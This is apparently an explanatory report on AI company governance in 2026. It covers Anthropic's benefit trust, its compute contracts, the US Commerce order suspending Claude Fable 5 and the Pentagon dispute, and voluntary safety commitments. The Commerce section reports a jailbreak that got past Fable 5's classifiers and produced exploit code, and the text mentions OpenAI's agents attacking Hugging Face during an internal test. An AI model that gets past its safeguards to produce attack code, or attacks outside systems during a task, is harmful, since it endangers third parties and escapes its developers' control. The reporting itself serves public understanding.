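In early October 2026, neither the trust agreement nor a related "voting agreement" was public. loops thought that the listing might lead to their publication, but that Anthropic should have published them sooner. The trust agreement would show how large a supermajority can override the trustees, and perhaps how many trustees must agree to remove a director. The voting agreement may oblige the trust to choose directors in certain ways. If the trust has promised to accept particular candidates, it would be much weaker than its four seats suggest.

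The trust does not have to make public filings of its own, but Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) closes with a commentary from the trustees. The company plans to publish the report every year, which goes further than Delaware law requires. Still, a commentary in the company's own report is a poor substitute for a record of what the trustees asked for and whether they got it.

### Powerless, ordinary or worth having?

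The best-known criticism of the trust, AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, predates the listing. It argues that stockholders can apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic has never shown publicly that the trustees could do anything stockholders dislike. The point about public evidence was fair and remains so as long as the supermajority rules are secret. The point about stockholder power is weaker now, because outside investors hold less than half of the general votes and the trust can elect a majority of directors without their approval. The people most able to override the trust are now the founders, who created it and have said they want it to last. That gives the trust some protection, but it depends on the founders' goodwill, and a dispute with them is one of the situations in which an independent trust would matter most.

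Mowshowitz complains instead that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Its membership supports his view. In 2023 Anthropic listed AI safety first among the kinds of expertise it wanted in trustees, but none of the four serving in October 2026 had made a career in it. The directors the trustees have chosen know how to run large companies. They may be good at spotting a chief executive who conceals bad news, which was the failure OpenAI's board alleged in 2023, but would find it harder to judge whether a test for deception in a model was sound. Stubbs, who also belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence and technology, is better placed than most to question technical evidence. Trustees can also ask for expert help, and no rule prevents them from putting an alignment researcher on the board.

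The law lets Anthropic's directors put profit first, whoever they are. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) describes the prospectus as leaving the company "wiggle room" on its founding promise. Anthropic's directors may weigh profit even on safety and security issues, where OpenAI's may consider only the mission.

The law professor Maroussia Lévesque compared Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic and reached a harsher conclusion, that structures of this kind cannot withstand financial pressure and that going public will weaken them further (Lévesque (2026), in *Coming Soon*, a summary of a forthcoming report). Anthropic is under heavy financial pressure. By Mowshowitz's count, it has committed to about $800 billion of computing, which it must pay for whether or not it releases its next model. Yet less than two weeks after its shares began trading, it announced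 that it would delay a training run by at least six weeks. This is only a mild test of the trust, because the delay is short and the chief executive favours it, whereas the trust exists for cases in which he does not. Lévesque also sees an advantage in the listing, since securities law holds public companies to stricter disclosure standards and shareholder activists gain new ways to press them.

Anthropic and the lawyers who designed the trust expected it to stay out of ordinary business and to focus on rare decisions whose consequences reach far beyond the company. The trustees' power to end a director's appointment can have an effect even if they never use it, because a director who knows about it has a reason to take catastrophic risk seriously long before any vote. Morley and colleagues call the trust "a kind of modest experiment" and defend the stockholders' failsafe because nobody had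 tried this before, and trustees who chose their own successors and answered to no one could also go wrong.

Research in company law and finance offers some support for shielding a board from investors. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida whose data Lichtenberg cites, looked at technology companies that have gone public since 1980. In the three years after listing, those with more than one class of stock outperformed similar companies by roughly 19 percentage points, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Insulating founders from investors has therefore not generally hurt shareholders, although successful founders may be the ones who can demand such terms. The figures don't measure safety, and most of those companies had no trust.

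Frazier called Anthropic's arrangement "one of the most interesting corporate governance experiments we've seen" and "a gamble of sorts" on the character of five people. He thought the founders' role in helping select the first trustees could either preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. Earlier trustees have chosen the later ones, but the trust's rules require them to consult the company, so it still has a say in each appointment.

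## Cloud and chip companies as owners, suppliers and lenders

OpenAI's nonprofit board and Anthropic's trust can choose directors, but neither owns the chips the two companies depend on. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and a few others supply most of the computing power. They also hold shares in the labs and help finance what the labs buy from them, so they can influence a lab without a seat on its board.

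### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and Fortune (2025) puts its total by October 2025 at more than $13 billion. Semafor reported in November 2023 that a large part of Microsoft's then-latest $10 billion commitment was credit for its cloud service, Azure, rather than cash. A lab can spend Azure credit only with Microsoft, so it cannot use that funding to buy computing elsewhere if the two fall out.

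For years Microsoft was also OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier. The two companies have loosened that arrangement in steps. Microsoft (2025, 2026) describes the two most recent ones.

| | Where OpenAI could buy computing | Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology |
|---|---|---|
| Until January 2025 | Microsoft only | Exclusive, ending at AGI |
| From January 2025 | Elsewhere, if Microsoft declined to supply it | Exclusive, ending at AGI |
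| From October 2025 | Anywhere, but OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services | Until 2032, exclusive until AGI |
| From April 2026 | Anywhere, and it can sell all its products through any cloud | Until 2032, not exclusive |

The references to AGI, or artificial general intelligence, come from an unusual term in OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft. In 2019 OpenAI licensed only its "pre-AGI" technology, so Microsoft's rights would end once OpenAI had built AI that outperforms people at most valuable work. OpenAI alone could decide when that had happened, so its nonprofit board could in principle have kept the most powerful systems from Microsoft, its largest investor.

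*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) recounts how OpenAI and Microsoft later redefined the trigger. According to documents reported by The Information, a 2023 agreement defined AGI as systems able to generate the maximum profits due to the earliest investors, about $100 billion. By that definition, a dangerous model that earned little would not have counted as AGI. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI, and extended Microsoft's licence to later models "with appropriate safety guardrails". The contract also set a compute threshold that would apply if Microsoft tried to build AGI with OpenAI's technology before a declaration, but the companies did not publish the number.

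In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft made OpenAI's payments to Microsoft "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison reads as the end of the AGI clause. The board thus lost a power it had never used and that the profit test had already made hard to use for safety. Microsoft also has rights to OpenAI's model weights. The public terms don't settle whether Microsoft could still offer a model that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had stopped OpenAI from releasing, and neither company has explained this.

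OpenAI still owes Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to an undisclosed cap. The news report *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts the share at 20 per cent. Microsoft held about 27 per cent of OpenAI after the 2025 conversion, but it does not choose the directors. Microsoft's power in November 2023 came from its offer to hire OpenAI's staff.

OpenAI now has more alternatives to Microsoft. In early 2026, Amazon announced a $50 billion investment in OpenAI, alongside a cloud deal that Microsoft complained about but did not challenge in court, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). Amazon had completed the investment by the end of July, for roughly 5 per cent of OpenAI, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI* (2026). Microsoft also depends on OpenAI as a customer. It recorded $24.1 billion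 of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, according to Prior's *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (2026), and OpenAI still owed it $6 billion at the end of that financial year.

### Anthropic's contracts

Anthropic has never relied on a single supplier to the same degree, but it rents nearly everything. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed leases worth $321.4 billion that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, 2026). Its largest cloud computing contracts are listed below, based on summaries of its stock market listing prospectus in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) and *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

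| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion by July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion by April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion by June 2033 | After a serious breach, or for capacity Microsoft fails to deliver |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion by 2029 | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

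If Anthropic uses less than the minimum from Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. Its contracts with SpaceXAI are more flexible, but either company can cancel them. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, which is nearly as much as the $3.3 billion a month it spent on all its computing, on average, in the third quarter of 2026. SpaceXAI, a direct competitor, could therefore withdraw a very large part of Anthropic's computing at three months' notice.

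Google, Amazon and Microsoft also compete with Anthropic. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn about its business from its orders (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Anthropic has responded by writing software that moves work between suppliers' chips, and by leasing more computing capacity from partners that build and run data centres for it.

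After Anthropic's listing, Google owned 13.4 per cent of the company and Amazon 14.6 per cent, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). Their shares carry no vote on general matters, so any power they have comes from their contracts. Google agreed to provide up to $20 billion of further financing, of which $10 billion remains, and can defer funding tied to revenue targets if Anthropic misses them. Anthropic has beaten the targets so far, but if it withheld a profitable model and fell short, it could lose access to this money just when it needed it. Amazon has offered up to $15 billion, released in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity, so the arrangement rewards expansion.

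Broadcom, which helps Google design its TPU chips, leases equipment to Anthropic and will accept up to $42 billion of the rent as debt. The debt carries 9 per cent interest, or 13 per cent if Anthropic takes it on during a contractual "Breach Period" (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Broadcom adds the interest to the debt every quarter, so $1 billion of unpaid rent would grow to $1.56 billion in five years at 9 per cent. Anthropic acknowledges in its filing that the loan creates potential conflicts of interest, according to *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* (Dina, 2026).

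Suppliers also guarantee loans made by others. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a company set up to borrow $34.5 billion, buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom guarantees part of any loss on $30 billion of that debt. The interest rate is 5.75 per cent a year on the largest guaranteed portion and 8.5 per cent on the unguaranteed portion. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the chips sold.

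Google gives similar support to data centres that the company Fluidstack rents on Anthropic's behalf. By July 2026 Google had guaranteed up to $44 billion of lease payments on data centres it does not own (Dina, 2026, *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent*). At one site, Google can take over the lease if Fluidstack stops paying. If a long pause left Anthropic unable to pay Fluidstack, that data centre could therefore pass to Google, a rival developer. Zinner rightly cautions that the existence of these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

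### Why the totals differ

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments range from $417 billion to $900.9 billion, though all come from versions of the same prospectus. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, reported $417 billion in future compute and infrastructure leases. Forlini added an order for Google's chips, worth $125 billion to $150 billion between 2028 and 2031, for a total of $542 billion to $567 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counted $475 billion of cloud purchases, or as much as $750 billion including chip leases. Mowshowitz counted about $800 billion. The highest figure, from the amendment of 10 November, covers purchase and lease obligations running to 2045, mostly for computing (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026).

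The figures differ partly because Anthropic kept signing contracts between one version and the next. Accounts also list leases separately from cloud purchases, and some figures include more of one than the other. The figures also treat uncertain payments differently. Kahn's includes all $120.5 billion for SpaceXAI, though Anthropic could avoid most of that by giving notice. Anthropic's own table of obligations leaves out the later order for Google's chips because the price depends on what suppliers deliver. With that order, the total would pass $1 trillion.

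The amount Anthropic would owe during a pause depends more on when its payments fall due than on any of these totals. Payments of $70.7 billion fall due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026, and $451.6 billion falls due before the end of 2030.

### What a fixed bill does to a pause

If Anthropic held back its next model for a year, it could still sell its existing models, but it has to pay the $70.7 billion whatever happens. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, 47 per cent more than in the second. The table shows three scenarios for that year.

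| Revenue during the year | Total revenue | Compute and other commitments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 20% a quarter, with the new model | $109.2 billion | $70.7 billion | +$38.5 billion |
| Stays at the third-quarter level | $67.8 billion | $70.7 billion | −$2.9 billion |
| Falls to half that level | $33.9 billion | $70.7 billion | −$36.8 billion |

The growth rate is only illustrative, and the table omits salaries and every other cost, but it still shows that Anthropic has ordered computing for a much larger business than it has now. If its revenue stayed flat, it would lose money. Revenue could also fall sharply because most customers pay by use and can leave at short notice, as Kahn emphasises.

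Anthropic could nevertheless pay for a pause of this length. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the listing raised about $117 billion more. The danger grows with time, because its commitments average about $117 billion a year from late 2027 to the end of 2030. If revenue stayed at half its present level, the money would last about three and a half years, again ignoring all other costs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the company plans its orders around a low-growth scenario near the tenth percentile, which should leave some margin.

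Anthropic owes its fixed payments whether or not it releases a model, so the contracts don't increase what it earns from a release. They do make a long pause in commercial growth very dangerous, because a company with fixed costs may go bankrupt where one with flexible costs could shrink and survive. A short pause in training is fairly cheap, because the payments cover the chips and not any particular use of them. If Anthropic stopped a training run, it could give those chips to safety research or to customers at little extra cost.

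### Labs inside companies that own their chips

Google DeepMind does not need to rent compute from another company, since its parent owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute. Google bought DeepMind, then a London start-up, in 2014. DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for more autonomy. They suggested, among other ideas, a legal structure of the kind nonprofits use, because they thought a single corporation should not control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, and in 2023 it merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group. Google's advertising profits could fund a much longer pause than Anthropic can afford, but no body outside the ordinary corporate structure could demand one.

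Mark Zuckerberg holds about 13 per cent of Meta's shares but roughly 60 per cent of the votes, because his shares carry ten votes each. Other shareholders could not vote in a different board if he halted a model at great expense, nor could they stop him from releasing one recklessly.

Elon Musk founded xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a public benefit corporation. CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI had given up that status by May 2024, at a time when Musk was accusing OpenAI in court of abandoning its mission. Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI in early 2026, and the lab is now called SpaceXAI. It develops models and also rents chips to Anthropic, initially for $1.25 billion a month, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). If a safety pause at SpaceXAI freed some of its chips, it could rent them out, perhaps to a competitor that was still training.

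### Do all of them give way to money?

In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) compares the legal structure of Google, an ordinary corporation, with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the power of large technology companies, published the paper in November 2026. OpenAI also allows a comparison over time because it has changed its legal form twice. Lévesque compares each company's legal form with its actions, examines ways to enforce its mission, and concludes that all three companies follow the market, "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest".

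Three companies are a small sample, and they compete for the same customers, chips and investors. If they behave alike, that shared pressure may be hiding the effect of their structures. But companies' responses to the European code of practice fit Lévesque's doubts about legal form. Google signed the whole code, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, although it has neither a trust nor a nonprofit above it. Meta, another ordinary corporation, refused to sign.

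Anthropic and OpenAI have sometimes acted against their commercial interests. Anthropic gave up sales in April 2026 when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations. Earlier that year it had refused to drop its limits on the military use of its models, at the risk of losing government business. OpenAI slowed its model development after the attack on Hugging Face. Its former board dismissed Sam Altman even though this endangered a planned sale of employees' shares, but investors and staff reversed the decision within days.

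These cases support a narrower version of Lévesque's claim. Anthropic's revenue rose steeply in the year it restricted Mythos Preview, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about six weeks after disclosing the attack, so neither company accepted a loss that threatened its position. Executives also appear to have made the lasting choices. No public evidence shows that Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's committee forced a costly decision on unwilling managers. The clearest case of a governance structure withstanding financial pressure came in 2025, when OpenAI backed away from its plan to end nonprofit control, but it did so under pressure from two attorneys general.

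### Could cloud companies act as safety regulators?

A cloud company can find out who its large customers are, see how many chips they use and cut them off. *Governing Through the Cloud*, a 2024 paper by Lennart Heim, Tim Fist and colleagues, proposed that governments use these abilities by having cloud companies keep records, verify customers' claims and help enforce rules. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a first step, which would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could assist cyberattacks. The Biden administration left office without completing the rule. The export rule of November 2026 gives suppliers a reason to check for Chinese ownership, but not to ask whether a customer's models are safe.

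No cloud company is publicly known to have withheld computing from a frontier developer because its models were unsafe, but cloud companies have refused service on other grounds. Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler in January 2021 because of posts encouraging violence. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some services for an Israeli military intelligence unit after *The Guardian* and its partners reported that the unit was storing Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Both companies acted after public controversy, and neither customer was essential to its provider's business.

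Cloud companies have strong reasons not to cut off the AI companies they supply. Google's stake in Anthropic was worth roughly $200 billion at the share price in the first week of trading, and Anthropic's cloud contract guarantees Google another $121.3 billion. Cutting Anthropic off could reduce the value of that stake. Unless the contract allowed it, it could also put Google in breach and free Anthropic from the minimum payments. Google also sells competing models, so if it refused to serve Anthropic on safety grounds, Anthropic could plausibly accuse it of using safety as an excuse to harm a rival, and a court might agree.

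A legal duty to refuse service would remove much of this risk, because the supplier would be following a regulator's decision instead of making its own. The regulator would still need to deal with every supplier at once. Anthropic can move work between Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, so none of them can see how much computing it uses in total, and an order to one would leave Anthropic with the chips of the other three.

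## The US government's June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's models

In June 2026, a report from Amazon led the US Commerce Department to restrict foreign access to Anthropic's newest public model and to a less guarded version of it. Researchers at Amazon, which supplies Anthropic with computing and owns part of it, had found a way around the public model's safeguards. Anthropic responded to the restrictions by taking both models offline worldwide. No cloud company is publicly known to have cut off a frontier developer over safety itself. Three months before the restrictions, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company would not drop its limits on military use.

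### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block risky requests.

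The Amazon researchers found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) contrasts his account with Anthropic's, in which the jailbreak was narrow and the flaws it exposed were minor.

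At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence for foreign access to either model, threatened criminal and civil penalties, and gave no specific reason. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

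Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and China's Kimi K2.7, and reported that all of them could write the same exploit code. Anthropic's stake in the result is reason for some suspicion, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed a letter calling the threat overstated. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He did not describe the evaluation's findings.

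### Whom the order covered

News reports differed on the order's scope. ChinaTechNews' *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026) says Commerce suspended "all foreign access", which could mean only access from abroad. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report, quotes broader terms from the letter, which required a licence to send the models to "any destination worldwide" or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the restriction covered foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

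In export law, a "foreign person" is someone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, with a few exceptions such as refugees. The order therefore barred an engineer in San Francisco on a work visa from using both models, but not a colleague with a green card. It also left Americans in the United States free to use the models, but they lost access because Anthropic had no quick way to tell them apart from everyone else.

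### What Anthropic gave in return

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, and talks continued daily. On 26 June, a second letter from Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff, and for Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. A third letter, on 30 June, lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

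The most concrete concession was a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, and that the answers that get through lack the detail an attacker would need. The lack of detail matters because attackers can retry. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of getting through, a hundred attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. The classifier also blocks more of customers' harmless requests during ordinary programming.

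According to Spencer Fane, the letter of 30 June lists three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic's own announcement is more specific. The company promised to give government evaluators early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on those models. It also promised to share information about serious jailbreaks quickly, reserve a "significant" amount of compute for government testing and research, and work towards a common industry standard. It gave no figure for the compute, and the detailed terms of the commitments are not public. Commerce can reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks the commitments or if "circumstances change", a phrase Commerce did not define.

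Anthropic also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did find the old safeguards that strong, it is hard to see what justified an emergency order.

### How a letter can create a licence requirement

BIS usually controls a product, such as an AI chip, through a public rule that lists its technical characteristics. It can act faster by privately notifying one company, in an "is informed" letter, that a particular export now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public comment. Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, often before issuing a broader public rule, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic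 “Export Controls Directive”* explains.

Lutnick cited two legal powers. Under the first, Commerce can require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The second, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

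The order used the concept of a "deemed export" to cover foreigners inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign engineer in California, the law treats the release as an export to the engineer's home country, since the engineer could take the knowledge there. Giving a foreign employee the weights of Fable 5 would probably count as a deemed export.

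An ordinary customer sends a prompt over the internet and gets an answer, but never receives the model's weights, which stay on servers that Anthropic controls. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this exchange as a release of the model's technology. BIS explained in 2016 that merely having potential access to technology is not a release. The government could reply that a rival can distil some of Fable 5's abilities from its answers. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though experts can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

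Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that BIS's website still carries its old opinions on cloud services, which contradict the letter. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS does not yet have that authority, though legislators sometimes write a bill only to remove doubt. BIS's November rule on rented chips did not rely on any such authority.

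Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers the government's authority plausible and offers a narrower basis for it. Export law covers information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include some tools for cyberattacks. A model's answer that contains a working attack might therefore be controlled technology, regardless of who owns the model. On this theory, Commerce could restrict dangerous answers, but it could justify blocking every answer only if Anthropic's filters did not work, and whether they worked was in dispute.

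The order's breadth is harder to defend. The military-intelligence rule names particular countries, but the order also covered Canadians and Japanese. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 Act requires for identifying emerging technologies. Kessler later said there had been no interagency review and that none was required.

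No court has settled these doubts. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so there were no controls left for a judge to suspend.

### The Pentagon's demand for fewer limits

Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The company loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

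On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The measure also bars contractors from using Claude for Pentagon work, but they may use it in work for other customers.

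The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, which is enough for the Pentagon to keep Claude out of its systems. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it doing work the department considered authorised (Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic said it was considering further review.

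In March the government treated Anthropic's ability to restrict Claude as a danger, and in June it insisted that Anthropic restrict Claude further. The two positions are compatible if the aim is for officials rather than the company to decide who may use a powerful model and for what. But neither followed from a general view of how safe a model should be.

Because the Pentagon was acting as a customer, Anthropic could refuse, lose the business and keep its limits. But when the Commerce Department used regulatory powers backed by criminal penalties and put every customer's access at risk, Anthropic changed its safeguards within three weeks.

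Some observers suspected that the June order continued the earlier quarrel. Hegseth celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable hacking ability. However, at the government's request, OpenAI also limited its 26 June release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Real security concerns and hostility towards Anthropic may both have motivated the order, and the public record does not show how much each mattered.

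### A fast power with few rules

The June order showed that the US government can take a frontier model off the market in an evening. None of the other cases was nearly as fast. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless makes the case that if a jailbreak might give foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and argue about the technical merits later. A regulator that had to finish its analysis first could act weeks too late.

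That power depends on the company running the model on its own servers. Commerce could not have withdrawn Kimi K2.7, and nobody can recall a model whose weights are already on thousands of computers. Export law deals with foreign access, so it is poorly suited to dangers that arise inside a developer. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, they were running in an internal test, so Commerce had no foreign customer to cut off. An order can also hamper repairs. For two weeks, the letter of 12 June kept Anthropic's foreign researchers from accessing the models whose safeguards the company was trying to fix.

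The case against secret orders is strongest for the days after the letter was sent. An emergency can excuse a letter without reasons on a Friday evening, but Anthropic's customers then waited more than two weeks without knowing what would end the suspension, and they had no hearing or appeal. Other developers could not tell what kind of jailbreak would lead to a similar letter. Companies also have a reason not to report problems to the government, since a report may give it grounds to shut down a product.

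A statute could fix most of these problems while still letting the government act quickly. It could allow an immediate suspension but require written reasons within a few days, a published standard and a quick court review. Anthropic asks for a similar law. Days before the order, Amodei argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism. Congress has not passed such a law.

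### Review before release

The government began building a review process before the dispute. CAISI already had testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and in May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. On 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. According to BGR (2026), the order was a scaled-back version of a draft he had rejected in May, reportedly after Sacks objected.

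Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before it goes to trusted partners. The public could wait longer because the partners get the model first, although many reports describe the period as 30 days before public release. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licensing of new models.

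Participation is therefore formally voluntary. But Kessler told Congress in July that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they do not follow the order's process. After the 18-day shutdown, a company would take that seriously. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system.

Officials presented the finished framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House on 4 August. According to Fortune (2026), the companies agreed to it, but the administration does not plan to publish it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a coalition of left- and right-wing groups that wants the text released, and notes that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A small company may so have to prepare for a review without seeing the rules,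 which its larger rivals have read. In mid-October the framework was still secret, and outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether a developer could also share a model with a foreign government for testing.

The order's classified threshold is based on what a model can do, which avoids some of the weaknesses of counting training compute. But it covers only hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that deceived its developer during tests, would not count as a covered frontier model unless it was also good at breaking into computers.

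## Voluntary safety commitments and Anthropic's training delay

The pre-release review that developers accepted in August 2026 is formally voluntary, like most commitments on frontier AI safety. Since 2023, companies have made such commitments to the White House and to governments meeting in Seoul, and published their own safety frameworks. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safety and security.

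### Promises to governments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, agreed with the White House on eight commitments. They would test models before release with help from outsiders, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights and let outsiders report flaws. They would also develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images, publish their models' abilities and limits, study AI's risks to society and apply AI to major social problems. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024. The text contained no penalties, and nobody was responsible for checking compliance.

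*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, uses a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments to score all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A company that protects its weights well but doesn't disclose this also scores zero, and companies have good reasons to keep their security secret. The low scores therefore show that outsiders could not confirm that companies kept this promise, not that companies broke it.

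The commitments that 16 companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 went further. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and define the level of risk it considered intolerable. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the model's risks below that level. Four more companies signed later. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts 12 companies that have adopted such frameworks, including Anthropic, which published the first.

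Researchers at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, assessed 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries and gave them scores from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 would still have scored only 52 per cent. Hardly any company had specified the capabilities at which it would pause development, so it was unclear when the most demanding promise made in Seoul would apply. The researchers graded the documents and did not test whether companies followed them.

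### How the promise to pause changed

The September 2023 version of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each required. According to GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. OpenAI and Google DeepMind built their frameworks on a similar idea, but all three companies have allowed for the possibility that rivals will not do the same.

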